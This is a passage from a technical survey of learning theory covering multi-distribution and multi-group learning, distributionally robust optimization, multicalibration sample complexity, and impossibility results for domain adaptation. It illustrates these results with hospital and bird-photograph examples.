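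Peng reduces the number of rounds instead. The last term in Hedge's guarantee is proportional to the range of the errors across domains within a round. If these errors all lie within about √ε of OPT, the game needs only 1/ε rounds instead of 1/ε², which is 20 instead of 400 when ε = 0.05. To keep the errors in this range, Peng starts each round by discarding the classifiers that do badly on any large part of the mixture, then runs a coarser copy of the same learner on those that remain. (Domains with unusually low error need a separate argument.) This improves the rate from (d+k)/ε⁴ to (d+k)/ε³. Using the improved learner as the inner copy lowers the exponent to 8/3, and further repetitions bring it arbitrarily close to 2. Zhang and colleagues describe the computing time of Peng's method as exponential. Their own algorithm needs only a routine for ERM.

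The agnostic rate overestimates the number of examples needed when the best classifier is good but not perfect. Zhang and Zhou prove a rate of (d+k)(OPT+ε)/ε², which covers both the realizable and agnostic cases. If OPT is 5%, the number of examples needed falls from 60,000 to 6,000.

These figures are not suitable for planning a study. The algorithm of Zhang and colleagues, with the constants in their proof and a 5% chance of failure, would draw about 35 trillion examples before its first fit. Constants in such proofs are usually far larger than necessary, and nobody would run the algorithm with them. The theorems do establish how the requirement grows, with each added domain requiring about 1/ε² more examples rather than d/ε².

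A more serious limitation is the assumption that the learner can request more examples from particular domains during learning. Awasthi and colleagues point out that dk/ε² examples are unavoidable if the dataset exists before learning starts. The hospitals may not all be equally hard, and when the sample sizes must be fixed in advance, no one yet knows which hospitals will need 40,000 examples. Most machine learning datasets are fixed before learning starts. A developer with 56 photographs of waterbirds on land can give them more weight but can't order more, so the additive rate has little relevance there. It is much more relevant to a hospital network with a labelling budget.

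### When the output has to be a fixed classifier

A proper learner must output one classifier from H, while an improper learner may output something else, such as a vote or a random draw. Zhang and colleagues prove that proper learning can require dk/ε² examples, as many as the obvious method. For the 50 hospitals, that is 2,000,000 examples, compared with 60,000 for an improper learner. Their theorem uses a specially constructed class and loss function and requires ε below 0.01, so it shows only that some problems are this hard. In *Rural Readiness*, Dwork, Ghasemi and Hu (2026) prove a similar lower bound, of order dk, for guarantees that extend to unseen domains, with an exception for classes in which every majority vote of members is also a member.

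Running the game and keeping just one of the classifiers it produces is not a reliable general method, because in Larsen and colleagues' example each classifier always fails on a different domain. They note that the best general guarantee for a single randomly drawn classifier is an error below 2k(OPT+ε) on all k domains, with probability one half. For 50 hospitals, that bound is 100(OPT+ε).

A majority vote would solve their example, because on every input all but one of the classifiers are right. It does not work for the two hospitals with different labels, because half of the classifiers follow each hospital and the vote is tied on every disputed input. If the developer breaks all the ties in favor of one hospital, the other has a 30% error.

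Larsen and colleagues proved by reduction from a matrix problem that no efficient method solves all such cases. The problem concerns an n × n table of zeros and ones in which each column is labelled + or −. A row is balanced if half of its ones are in + columns and half in − columns. In 2011 Charikar, Newman and Nikolov proved that, for some constant c, it is NP-hard to distinguish tables where some labelling balances every row from tables where every labelling leaves some row with at least c√n more ones under one sign than the other.

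The reduction turns the table into a learning problem:

1. Each column becomes an input, and H can label these n inputs in every possible way.
2. Each row becomes two domains. Both draw uniformly from the inputs where the row has a one. The first domain labels all of them +, and the second labels all of them −.
3. A classifier's errors on the two domains of a row add up to 100%. If it balances the row, both errors are 50%. If it leaves a surplus of c√n, one of them is at least 50% plus c/(2√n).
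4. As long as n is at most c²/(4ε²), that excess is at least ε. A learner that always finds a fixed classifier within ε of the best would therefore reveal which kind of table it was given.

With three inputs and the rows 110, 011 and 101, two inputs must get the same label. Some row contains exactly those two, so one of its domains has an error of 100%. With four inputs and the rows 1100, 0110, 0011 and 1001, alternating labels give each row one input of each label, so the error is 50% on all eight domains. Small tables like these are easy to solve by hand, but a fast learner for large ones would give a fast randomised algorithm for every problem in NP, the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly. Nearly all computer scientists believe that no such algorithm exists.

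Larsen and colleagues can extend the construction to errors below 50% by adding one input that every domain labels the same way and giving it most of the probability. The argument weakens as the best error approaches zero, which is consistent with the fact that a vote works in the realisable case.

The construction also depends on the disputed inputs being common. Each makes up at least 1/n of its domain, which is at least of order ε². If every input is rare, as with high-resolution scans but not blank forms, a fixed classifier can come close to the random draw's expected error at every hospital, even when the hospitals disagree. It is built by independently drawing one classifier from the game's output for each possible input and always using that classifier's prediction for that input. The error at any hospital is then a sum of many small independent contributions, so it will be close to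 its expected value. For example, if no single input accounts for more than one in 10,000 patients at any of the 50 hospitals, the chance that any hospital's error is more than 2.5 percentage points from its expected value is below one in 2,000. This follows from Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on such sums that Larsen and colleagues also use. *Agnostic Learning by Imitating* (2026) applies the same idea to a single distribution, with one independent draw for each small region of the input space.

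Larsen and colleagues give an efficient method that also handles common inputs under pure covariate shift, where each input has the same best prediction in every domain. After running the game, the learner draws about 1/ε² more examples from each domain, or about k/ε² in total (20,000 for the 50 hospitals). If an input occurs often enough to show a clear majority label, the classifier uses that label. For every other input, it fixes one random draw as above. The proof requires a finite set of possible inputs, a condition that any data a computer can store will meet. The learner does not have to store a prediction for every input, because a hash function, which turns each input into a reproducible random-looking number, can make the draws.

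The two results don't settle whether a learner with unlimited computing time, but access to H only through ERM, can find a fixed classifier from about (d+k)/ε² examples. Larsen and colleagues left this question open in 2024 and noted that such a classifier would have to lie outside H. A result on a related problem, multicalibration, is somewhat encouraging. Multicalibration requires predicted probabilities to match the observed frequencies within many groups, and *Optimal Deterministic Multicalibration and Omniprediction* (2026) obtains fixed predictors for it with as few examples as randomised ones.

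The random draw is unnecessary when the loss is convex in the model's parameters, as in logistic regression. Averaging the parameters from all rounds then gives one fixed model, and by convexity its loss on each group is no higher than the average loss of the rounds. Bai, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization with Flexible Sample Queries*, study this case for group DRO, which minimises the loss on the worst group. For m groups, their algorithm takes about m log(m)/ε² examples, with constants that depend on the range of the parameters and the steepness of the loss. It also lets the number of examples vary from round to round, which helps when the doctors labelling the data have more time in some weeks than in others.

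But the guarantee applies to the loss, not the share of wrong labels. For the two hospitals, the fair compromise on a disputed input is a predicted probability of 50%. If a fixed rule then converts that probability to the same label for every disputed input, one hospital again has a 30% error. The averaging argument also does not cover neural networks, because their losses are not convex.

### Label noise and the cost of checking

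The realisable rate is 20 times better than the agnostic one at ε = 0.05, and real data usually fall between the two cases. Bounded label noise is a common model of this middle ground. It assumes that one classifier in H gives the more probable label for every input on every domain, and that the chance of a different label stays below some limit under one half. On a single domain, ERM still needs only about d/ε examples if the limit is a constant such as 25%. One might hope to need only (d+k)/ε examples for k domains.

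Hanashiro and colleagues proved in February 2026 that this is too optimistic. Their lower bound is

d/ε + k · min(1/ε², d/ε).

For the 50 hospitals, the formula gives 2,000 + 20,000 = 22,000 examples, rather than the hoped-for 3,000. Well-behaved noise reduces the number of examples needed to fit the classifier, but the learner also needs examples to find out at which hospitals the classifier works.

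Without label noise, a small sample is enough to detect a classifier with a 5% error, since it gets through 60 examples without a mistake less than 5% of the time. If a quarter of the labels are wrong, the learner has to tell an error of 25% from one of 30%. With 400 examples, which is 1/ε² for ε = 0.05, the measured error has a standard deviation of about 2.2 points, so the gap is only a little over two standard deviations.

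The alternative is to learn a good classifier for that hospital first and compare the candidate with it on the same examples. The noise cancels wherever the two agree, and the comparison takes only about 1/ε examples. However, learning the reference classifier takes d/ε examples, which is 2,000 in this case. Hanashiro and colleagues prove that no test does better than whichever of these two options needs fewer examples.

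The proof shows that learning can't take much less data than testing, even though the learner isn't asked to certify anything. If a learner can produce good classifiers for all the domains, its outputs can serve as the reference in the comparison above, so testing a candidate this way takes only a little more data than learning does. Testing k domains takes k times as much data as testing one, because the candidate could fail at any of the hospitals. In the hard case of the proof, the rule "never raise an alarm" is optimal at every hospital except possibly one, where a few rare inputs need the opposite label.

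The proof requires d and 1/ε to be above 40 million, so the 22,000 illustrates the formula and is not a proven minimum for these hospitals. The algorithms that match the lower bound have an easier task than the others in this section, since they may give each domain its own classifier. They follow the halving method for the realisable case, and if the best worst-case error is unknown, they raise their guess of it in steps of ε/2 until half of the remaining domains pass. The lower bound also applies to a single shared classifier, because a learner could give every domain the same one. It is an open question whether a shared classifier can also reach this rate.

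The learner needs even more examples if it must come within ε of each domain's own Bayes error without knowing that error. This requirement is close to the regret targets of the previous section. Hanashiro and colleagues prove an additional term of k√d/ε, which is 10,000 examples for the 50 hospitals and exceeds k/ε² once d is greater than 1/ε².

The square root comes from the same calculation as the birthday problem. In a hospital where a fraction ε of patients have one of d rare inputs, the label might be positive for 46.5% of patients with each rare input, or the rate might vary between those inputs but average 46.5%. A learner that sees each rare input at most once cannot tell these two cases apart. It has to see some rare input twice, which takes about √d patients with rare inputs and so about √d/ε patients in all. The theorem again requires a very large d, above 70 billion. The number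 of patients actually needed may be higher still. If it reached dk/ε, pooling data from several hospitals would not help in the worst case, since learning each one separately takes just as many patients.

### Choosing which examples to label

In medicine, unlabelled records are often plentiful, but specialists have little time to label them. An active learner has access to unlabelled inputs and requests labels for only some of them. Zhang and Zhou study how many labels multi-distribution learning needs in this setting. Their learner keeps a set of plausible classifiers, requests labels only where these classifiers disagree, discards the classifiers that do badly, and repeats with a smaller target error.

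How much this saves depends on how quickly the region of disagreement shrinks, which the disagreement coefficient θ measures. For a given r, take all classifiers that differ from the best one on at most a fraction r of the inputs, and divide the share of inputs on which at least two of them disagree by r. The coefficient is the largest value of this ratio over all r above a small minimum. For the rule "raise an alarm if the blood pressure is above t", the classifiers within r of the best differ only in a band around the best threshold that contains at most a fraction 2r of the patients, so θ is at most 2. For richer classes, θ can be as large as 1/ε, and then the saving is small or zero.

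When the best worst-case error is at most ε/100, the learner needs about θ(d+k) ln(1/ε) labels, where θ is the value for the worst domain. For the blood-pressure rule with 50 clinics and ε = 0.001, that is about 700 labels, compared with about 51,000 for a learner that labels everything it draws. Zhang and Zhou prove that the rate is optimal in this regime.

With more noise, the number becomes

θ(d+k)(ln(1/ε) + OPT²/ε²) + k·OPT/ε².

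If OPT is 5% and ε is 1%, the first part is about 3,000 labels for the 50 clinics and the last term is 25,000 labels. The last term does not contain θ, so a simpler class of rules does not reduce it. Zhang and Zhou prove that proper learners cannot avoid this term. It has nearly the same form as the number of examples Hanashiro and colleagues need to test one classifier on one domain, which is about (OPT+ε)/ε². Choosing the most informative patients helps to find a good threshold, but measuring a clinic's error rate requires a sample of its ordinary patients.

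## Groups that nobody has listed in advance

In multi-distribution learning, each domain supplies its own labelled sample, but many developers have only one pooled dataset and no record of the groups that matter. *Distributionally Robust Losses for Latent Covariate Mixtures* (Duchi, Hashimoto and Namkoong, 2020) gives the example of US lenders, who are allowed to ask loan applicants about race only to show that they comply with anti-discrimination rules. A developer without group labels can still assume that any group worth protecting makes up at least a share α of the population, and require low error on every subpopulation of that size or larger.

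### Every subpopulation above a given size

If error means the fraction of wrong labels, this promise adds nothing to a promise about the overall error, even though it looks like the strongest one a developer could make without naming a group.

Let err be the classifier's overall error. If err is at least α, the people whom the classifier gets wrong already form a large enough subpopulation, and its error is 100%. If err is below α, the worst subpopulation of share α contains all of these people and fills its remaining places with others, so its error is err/α. Larger subpopulations only add more correct predictions. The highest error on any subpopulation of share α or more is therefore

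min(1, err/α).

*Boosted CVaR Classification* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2021) proves that a deterministic classifier's error on the worst fraction α of the population is its overall error divided by α, up to a maximum of 100%. A classifier with 5% overall error therefore has 25% error on the worst fifth of the population, 50% on the worst tenth and 100% on the worst twentieth. Since the result depends only on overall error and α, the deterministic classifier with the lowest overall error also has the lowest worst-subpopulation error, and both errors can be estimated from the same test set.

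Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016), in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, found the same problem in a wider family of methods. Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) minimises the largest loss over all distributions close to the training distribution. One can picture an adversary who reweights the training examples, with a limit on how far the weights may differ from equal. If the loss is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one, the adversary does best by shifting weight onto the mistakes, and the resulting increase in loss depends only on how common mistakes are. Hu and colleagues prove that the robust objective then ranks any two classifiers in the same order as their ordinary error, as long as the worst-case error is below 100%.

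Training normally uses a smoother loss that also measures how wrong a prediction is, so robust training can still produce a different classifier from ERM. But for two-class problems, Hu and colleagues show that any solution of robust training also solves ERM with a steeper loss, which penalises large mistakes more heavily. The steeper loss makes the classifier more sensitive to outliers, such as mislabelled examples, but doesn't target any real group. On all eight datasets in their main experiment, robust training had a higher overall error than ERM, by 0.1 to 5.6 points. Their theorem implies that its worst-case error was no better either.

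The formula does not apply to randomised classifiers. Zhai and colleagues describe five classifiers with 10% error each, no two of which misclassify the same example. Any one of them used alone is always wrong on the same tenth of the population. Drawing one of the five at random for each prediction leaves the average error at 10%, but nobody's chance of a wrong label exceeds 20%. About as many people get a wrong label as before, but nobody can say beforehand who they will be, which matters if the alternative is to fail the same people every time.

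### The case for ignoring group labels

The idea has more force when the loss is graded. Duchi and Namkoong (2018), in *Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization*, aim for a loss that is low on nearly all inputs instead of only on average. They write the average loss of the worst subpopulation of share α as

min over η of { η + E[max(loss − η, 0)]/α }.

At the best threshold η, losses below η have no influence, so training concentrates on the hardest examples. With a loss of 0 or 1, the expression is linear in η between 0 and 1, so its minimum is the smaller of its end values, err/α and 1, which matches the earlier formula. Squared error gives a different result. Suppose everyone must receive the same prediction, and the outcomes are near 0 for 90% of people and near 10 for the rest. Ordinary training picks about 1. As α shrinks, the robust choice moves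 to 5, halfway between the groups, even though the learner never knows who belongs to which group.

Guarantees for unlisted groups require more data. For one of the broader sets of distributions that Duchi and Namkoong consider, the excess loss shrinks with the inverse cube root of the number of examples instead of the inverse square root. Ignoring constants, reaching an excess loss of 0.05 then takes 8,000 examples rather than 400.

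*Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues, 2018) gave a practical reason to accept this trade-off. People tend to leave a service that works badly for them, and they then stop contributing training data. In one of the paper's simulations, two groups of equal size start with similar, high accuracy, and each loses users in proportion to its error. When chance makes one group slightly smaller, retraining favours the larger group, and more of the smaller group leave. After 500 rounds of ERM, the smaller group had almost vanished from the data. DRO kept accuracy for the smaller group at about 80%.

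The developer needs to know only a lower limit α on the size of the smallest group. The DRO objective then bounds every group's loss if the adversary can put all the weight on any group of that size. The bound is tight when members of a group have similar losses, and loose when a well-served group contains a few people with very high losses, because the adversary can pick out those people instead.

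They also tested the method on people. They trained autocomplete systems on 366,361 tweets in African-American and Standard-American English, varying the share of each dialect, and asked 1,000 online workers to retype tweets with the systems' help. They used the workers' answers to simulate how the user base would change over time. For the minority dialect, DRO raised median satisfaction from 3.7 to 4.0 on a five-point scale and the share of users who would keep using the system from 70% to 85%, with only slight losses for the majority dialect.

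This evidence is encouraging but indirect. The long-run dynamics come from a simulation, and the workers retyped tweets that the experimenters assigned to them regardless of their own dialect. Hashimoto and colleagues advise against using the method for loans, criminal justice or admissions, because the high-loss people it finds may not match the groups that have suffered discrimination. An attacker could also plant high-loss examples that look like a minority.

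### Restricting what counts as a group

The formula min(1, err/α) treats every set of people as a group, including the set of people the classifier gets wrong. The guarantee becomes informative again when fewer sets count as groups. When Hu and colleagues let the adversary change only the class proportions, robust training cut the worst-case error on a letter-recognition task from 36.6% to 22.5%, while the overall error rose from 14.3% to 19.3%. But this approach requires someone to specify the groups.

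A weaker restriction is that groups may depend only on the inputs. In the earlier example, three in ten patients with identical records return to hospital. Suppose a classifier predicts "no return" for all of them. Without restrictions, the patients who return form a group with 100% error, but nobody could pick them out from their records. If groups may depend only on the records, each group of these patients has an error of 30%.

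Duchi and colleagues point out that this restriction achieves nothing if the inputs determine the label. If every photograph clearly shows which bird it contains, for example, the misclassified photographs form an admissible group, and the formula applies again. They suggest defining groups by a few chosen attributes, such as location, and averaging over everything else. Suppose a country has ten regions of equal size, and a classifier has 2% error in eight of them, 10% in the ninth and 20% in the tenth. Its overall error is 4.6%, so the unrestricted formula gives 23% for the worst fifth of the population, while the worst fifth by region has 15% error. The formula also gives 23% for a classifier with 4.6% error in every region, but that classifier's worst fifth by region has only 4.6% error, so the regional criterion distinguishes the two.

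With many attributes, few people share the same values, so the learner has to assume that the expected loss changes smoothly from one combination to the next. In one version of the guarantee by Duchi and colleagues, the excess loss shrinks as n^(−1/(d+1)) for n examples and d attributes. With ten attributes, halving the excess loss takes about 2,000 times as much data. Their method did better in experiments than this rate suggests, and they suspect the guarantee is too pessimistic. Their main method also assumes that the attributes capture whatever makes the groups' labels differ. If income affects the outcome but is missing from the data, the method has to be extended to allow for it.

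*Bitrate-Constrained DRO* (2023) limits the length of a group's description. One bit is enough to separate land from water backgrounds in the bird photographs, if the background is among the features available for describing groups. If 5% of the 4,795 training images had wrong labels at random, listing them would take about 1,400 bits. An adversary limited to a few bits can therefore raise the weight of birds on unusual backgrounds but can't single out the mislabelled images. In practice, the adversary is a small neural network that assigns the weights, and a penalty limits how much information about each example it can use. The learner and the adversary train alternately.

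The assumption that real groups are simple is plausible for groups defined by background or lighting, but less plausible for a group that can be identified only by combining many medical measurements. The method does not protect such a group. The length of a group's description also depends on the features the adversary uses to build it.

### Learning for a family of overlapping groups

Multi-group learning replaces the assumption about simplicity with an explicit family G of groups, such as every combination of up to three recorded attributes. Rothblum and Yona aim for an error on each group close to that of the best classifier in H for that group. If the groups do not overlap, the learner can use each group's own best classifier. But an elderly diabetic patient belongs to at least two groups, and the best classifiers for those groups may give different predictions.

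Despite this disagreement, predicting the more probable label for each input is best for every group at once, as it is under pure covariate shift. The groups are all sets of inputs from one population, so each input has the same label probabilities whichever group one considers. The argument requires group membership to depend only on the input, so it covers "photographs taken on land" but not "waterbirds photographed on land".

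It also requires a group's loss to be an average over its members. Rothblum and Yona mention that the multi-group target can be impossible when the loss is the average of the false-positive and false-negative rates. A classifier minimises this loss within a group by predicting "return" when a patient's risk exceeds the group's average risk. If a patient with a 30% risk belongs to one group with an average of 10% and another with an average of 50%, the classifier would need to predict "return" for the first group and "no return" for the second.

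For ordinary error, Tosh and Hsu's *Simple and near-optimal algorithms for hidden stratification and multi-group learning* gives a procedure that is easy to follow:

1. Start with a classifier from H that does well on the whole population.
2. Look for a group g and a classifier h in H such that h has an error on g at least ε below that of the current predictor.
3. If there is such a pair, put the rule "if x is in g, use h" in front of all the earlier rules, and return to step 2.
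4. Otherwise stop.

Adding a rule may raise the error on an overlapping group, but step 2 will then find that group. The process must end because each new rule lowers the overall error by at least ε times the share of g. If every group contains at least 5% of the population and ε is 5 points, each rule removes at least a quarter of a point, so a predictor that starts with 10% error can gain at most 40 rules. (This assumes exact knowledge of the errors. With samples, the steps need a margin.)

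These short lists of rules need a lot of data. Suppose that G contains a million groups, H contains a million classifiers, the smallest group has 1% of the data, and the group of interest has 10,000 examples. Ignoring constants, Tosh and Hsu's guarantee allows an excess error of about 65 points for the list and 5.3 points for a more complicated randomised predictor. A learner who knew in advance which group mattered would have an excess of 3.7 points, so covering a million groups instead of one adds only 1.6 points for the randomised predictor. Neither the list nor the randomised predictor has a useful guarantee for a group with only 50 examples.

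Computation was a bigger obstacle than data, because the algorithms with the best rate track every pair of a group and a classifier, which is a trillion pairs in this example. *Sample-Optimal Multi-Group Learning with an ERM Oracle* (Okoroafor, 2026) removes this obstacle if a routine for weighted ERM over such pairs is available. Its algorithm uses about (d_G + d_H)/ε² examples, where d_G and d_H are the VC dimensions of G and H, and ε limits the excess error multiplied by the group's share of the population. Limiting the excess to 5 points on a group with a 10% share requires ε = 0.005, so with d_G = 10 and d_H = 100 the algorithm uses about 4.4 million examples.

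Even in the realisable case, covering all groups at once requires more examples than the usual d/ε. *The price of multi-group transductive learning* (2026) proves that the number must be larger by a small factor, about ln(1/ε), which is 4.6 for ε = 0.01. The factor matters when an auditor may pick the group after seeing the training data. If the choice of group does not depend on the data, the algorithm in *A One-Inclusion Graph Approach to Multi-Group Learning* (2026) achieves the optimal rate for a single group.

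The guarantee's value depends on the choice of G and H. Rothblum and Yona warn that a developer who wants to discriminate against a group could delete the features that identify it, or fill H with classifiers that all do badly on that group. The classifier would then meet the multi-group target and still do badly on that group.

### Multiaccuracy and multicalibration

Some guarantees concern predicted probabilities instead of labels. Let p(x) be the predicted probability that y = 1, and write 1[·] for a quantity that equals 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. A predictor is multiaccurate if, for every group g in G,

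|E[(y − p(x)) · 1[x ∈ g]]| ≤ ε.

It is multicalibrated if, for every g in G,

Σ_v |E[(y − v) · 1[x ∈ g and p(x) = v]]| ≤ ε,

where v runs over the values that p can take. Multiaccuracy requires the average prediction in each group to be about right. Multicalibration requires this separately for the members who receive each particular prediction.

Suppose half of a group has a 10% risk of returning to hospital and the other half has a 50% risk. A predictor that swaps the two numbers has the right average of 30%, so it can be multiaccurate, but it isn't multicalibrated, because 50% of the patients it assigns a 10% risk return to hospital. A predictor that assigns everyone a 30% risk is calibrated on this group, even though the halves have different risks. Multicalibration rules it out only if G also contains one of the halves. Both definitions weight a group's error by its size, so a 10-point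 bias on a group that makes up 2% of the population counts as only 0.002.

Their promise under covariate shift follows from a short calculation. Suppose the new population differs from the old one only in how common the inputs are, and that the ratio of new to old frequency at x is a weighted sum of group memberships, Σ_g c_g · 1[x ∈ g]. For a multiaccurate predictor, the bias on the new population is then

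|E_new[y − p(x)]| = |Σ_g c_g · E[(y − p(x)) · 1[x ∈ g]]| ≤ ε · Σ_g |c_g|.

If a group grows from 10% to 50% of the population, its members become 5 times as common and everyone else about 0.56 times as common. If G also contains the whole population, the coefficients are 0.56 for the population and 4.44 for the group, so a bias of at most 0.01 becomes at most 0.05. The same calculation for each predicted value shows that a multicalibrated predictor stays approximately calibrated. In *Multigroup Robustness*, Hu, Peale and Shen (2024) credit Kim and colleagues (2022) with a general result of this kind. Hu, Peale and Shen prove that multiaccuracy limits how much corrupted training data in one group can move the average prediction for another.

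Neither property helps if the label probabilities for a given input change, or if the frequencies change in a way that the groups cannot express. The properties also don't guarantee few wrong labels. A predictor that gets the frequencies right can still give everyone a 30% chance of return, and a 50% threshold then labels everyone "no return".

*The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) proves that the minimum number of examples for multicalibration is about 1/ε³, up to logarithmic factors, even for randomised predictors. Plain calibration on the whole population needs only about 1/ε², because predicting the overall average for everyone is enough. For ε = 0.01, the number rises from 10,000 to 1,000,000. The hard case has about m = 1/ε different inputs, whose label probabilities increase in steps of about 1/m. To be multicalibrated on a fairly small family of groups, the predictor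 must get most of these probabilities right. Estimating each one to within 1/m takes about m² examples, so estimating all m takes about m³. If the number of groups stays fixed as ε shrinks, about 1/ε² examples are still enough, since the learner can estimate one average for each combination of group memberships.

Some quantities cannot be multicalibrated on their own. *Sample Complexity of Multicalibration for Multilevel Properties* (Lu, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of predicting the variance of an outcome that is always 1 for one kind of patient and always 2 for another. The variance within each kind is 0, so a calibrated predictor must output 0 for everybody. But the variance among all patients who receive that prediction is 1/4. The requirements for different groups can therefore conflict even within one population. Predicting the mean together with the variance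 removes the conflict but raises the number of examples needed to about 1/ε⁴.

### Why no guarantee reaches every individual

One could go further and make every input its own group. Statisticians have studied this for prediction sets, which list several possible labels and should contain the true one with a stated probability. (Such sets can also come with guarantees for new domains.) Achieving 90% coverage on average over a population is easy, even without assumptions about its distribution. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *The Limits of Distribution-Free Conditional Predictive Inference*, examine the stricter requirement of 90% coverage at every input. Earlier theorems had shown that no useful prediction sets can guarantee this without those assumptions.

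The proof relies on a change that cannot be detected from the sample. Suppose there are ten possible labels and 10,000 training examples, and each individual input has probability zero.

1. Choose any input x and any label y, and draw a region around x so small that only one person in a million falls inside it.
2. Imagine a second population that is identical except that everyone inside the region has the label y.
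3. A training sample has only about a 1% chance of including anyone from the region. Otherwise the two populations produce the same samples, and the method outputs the same prediction sets.
4. The guarantee has to hold in the second population too, so the sets inside the region must contain y at least 90% of the time. In the original population they must therefore contain y at least 89% of the time.
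5. This is true for each of the ten labels, so the sets near x contain at least 8.9 labels on average.

As the regions shrink, the figure approaches nine. A method that ignores the data and lists all ten labels with probability 90% and no labels otherwise does equally well. The argument fails if inputs repeat often enough for the learner to estimate their label probabilities directly.

Barber and colleagues also consider guaranteeing 90% coverage on every subpopulation with a share of at least 5%. One simple method is to aim for 99.5% coverage overall, because the formula min(1, err/α) then limits the failure rate on any such subpopulation to 0.5%/5% = 10%. They prove that no method can do substantially better without further assumptions. The prediction sets may have to be very large, since they can leave out the true label for at most one person in 200.

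*Generalizing to any diverse distribution* (Loukas, Martinkus and colleagues, 2024) requires a minimum diversity of the test population instead of a minimum size. Its entropy, a measure of how spread out the inputs are, must be within γ of the entropy of a uniform distribution over all inputs. For γ = 3, this allows a test population spread evenly over any 5% of the inputs. The paper's bound on the worst-case error therefore falls below 100% only if the error under the uniform distribution is below e^(−γ), or about 5%. If that error is 0.1%, the bound is still 53%, because a test population can take about half its members from the misclassified inputs and remain diverse enough.

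## Why an unseen domain needs an assumption

The guarantees so far need labelled examples from every domain or population they cover, and a hospital that buys a classifier next year has supplied none. Suppose all the training data come from adults and the new hospital treats only children. Rule 1 raises an alarm for every patient whose blood pressure is above 140. Rule 2 does the same for adults and the opposite for children. The rules agree on every training example and disagree on every patient at the new hospital. Each prediction a classifier makes there is therefore wrong under exactly one of the rules, so its error rates under the two rules add up to 100%. At least one of them is 50% or more, which is no better than tossing a coin.

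More adult records do not help, and neither do unlabelled records of children. To guarantee an error below 50%, the developer has to assume something that excludes one of the rules, and cannot confirm that assumption from the adult data.

### The adaptation bound

In domain adaptation, the learner has labelled examples from a source domain S and inputs without labels from a target domain T. This is easier than preparing for a hospital about which nothing is known. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved that every classifier h in a hypothesis class H satisfies

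err_T(h) ≤ err_S(h) + D + λ.

The source error err_S(h) can be estimated from the labelled examples. The divergence D measures how differently the two domains look to classifiers in H:

D = max over h, h′ in H of |Pr_S[h(x) ≠ h′(x)] − Pr_T[h(x) ≠ h′(x)]|.

Two classifiers of the form "raise an alarm if the blood pressure is above t" disagree on the patients whose blood pressure is between their thresholds. D is then the largest difference between the hospitals in the share of patients in any one blood pressure range. The last term, λ, is the lowest total error, err_S(f) + err_T(f), of any single classifier f in H. If the source error is 5%, D is 8 percentage points and λ is 3%, the target error is at most 16%.

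The proof compares h with the best shared classifier f. If h is wrong on a target input, then either f is wrong there too or h and f disagree, so err_T(h) ≤ err_T(f) + Pr_T[h ≠ f]. The probability that h and f disagree differs between T and S by at most D. On S, they can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, so Pr_S[h ≠ f] ≤ err_S(h) + err_S(f). Combining these inequalities gives the bound.

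Unlabelled data are enough to estimate D. The developer trains a classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs by whether two members of H disagree on them. If the best such classifier misclassifies 46% of the inputs from each domain, D is 100% − 46% − 46% = 8 points. But the proof adds a large allowance for sampling error. For the blood-pressure rules, this allowance is 19 points at 95% confidence, even with 10,000 patients from each hospital.

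Estimating λ takes target labels, which the learner doesn't have. For the two hospitals that see the same patients and label 30% of them differently, D is zero and λ is 30%. The classifier that always matches hospital 1 has no source error and a 30% target error, so the bound is exact. But λ also depends on the class of classifiers. The two clinics with low, normal and high blood pressure agreed on every label, yet no single-threshold rule had errors at the two clinics that added up to less than 50%. *A Survey on Domain Adaptation Theory* (Redko, Morvant and colleagues, 2020) tabulates about two dozen families of bounds, and most of them also contain a term that nobody can estimate from the available data.

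### Why covariate shift is not enough

Many methods for new domains assume covariate shift, under which each input keeps its label probabilities. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* that this assumption can replace neither the condition on D nor the one on λ. If either condition is dropped, then for any learner and any sample sizes, some labelling rule that meets the remaining conditions gives the learner a target error of at least 50% with probability at least one half.

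The children's hospital shows why covariate shift and a small λ are not enough. If H contains rules 1 and 2, then whichever rule is correct, H contains a classifier that is perfect on both domains, so λ is zero. Covariate shift also holds, since no patient in the source is a child. The learner still fails because D is 100 points.

Covariate shift with a small D fails too, as a version of their counterexample with whole numbers shows:

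1. The inputs are the numbers from 1 to 200. The source draws odd numbers with equal probability, and they all have the label 0. The target draws even numbers with equal probability.
2. H contains the rules "1 below t, otherwise 0". Two of these rules disagree on a run of consecutive numbers. Any such run contains equally many odd and even numbers, or one more of either kind, so D is at most 1/100.
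3. The even numbers have either all the label 0 or all the label 1. Covariate shift holds in both cases, because no number occurs in both domains.
4. The learner's data are the same in both cases. A classifier that outputs 1 on a share p of the even numbers has a target error of p in one case and 1 − p in the other, so its error is at least 50% in one of them.

If the even numbers are labeled 1, λ is 100%, because raising the threshold to get more even numbers right gets at least as many odd numbers wrong. Adding the rule "1 for even numbers" to H would only move the problem from λ to D. It would reduce λ to zero but raise D to 100 points, because this rule and "always 0" agree on the whole source and disagree on the whole target.

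Real labels rarely alternate like this, but the problem remains because real inputs rarely repeat. If no two scans are identical, covariate shift alone does not restrict the label of a new scan, so one must also assume that similar scans tend to have the same label. Including a few even numbers in the source does not help much either, because a sample can easily miss them. Enough data would eventually determine the labels, but the amount needed depends on the number of possible inputs. In *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, Ben-David and Urner prove that the total sample size can grow without limit with the size of the input space, even under strong assumptions about how the domains are related and when a small class contains a perfect classifier for the target. In some settings, most of that sample can be unlabelled target inputs, which are often much cheaper than labelled ones.

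The example with the numbers also shows that a later bound is missing a condition. *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, 2019) replaces λ with the average difference between the domains' labelling rules, which is zero under covariate shift, and states the result for every hypothesis class. But for the classifier "always 0", the bound would be 1%, while the actual error is 100% if the even numbers have the label 1. The bound holds when the labelling rule belongs to H.

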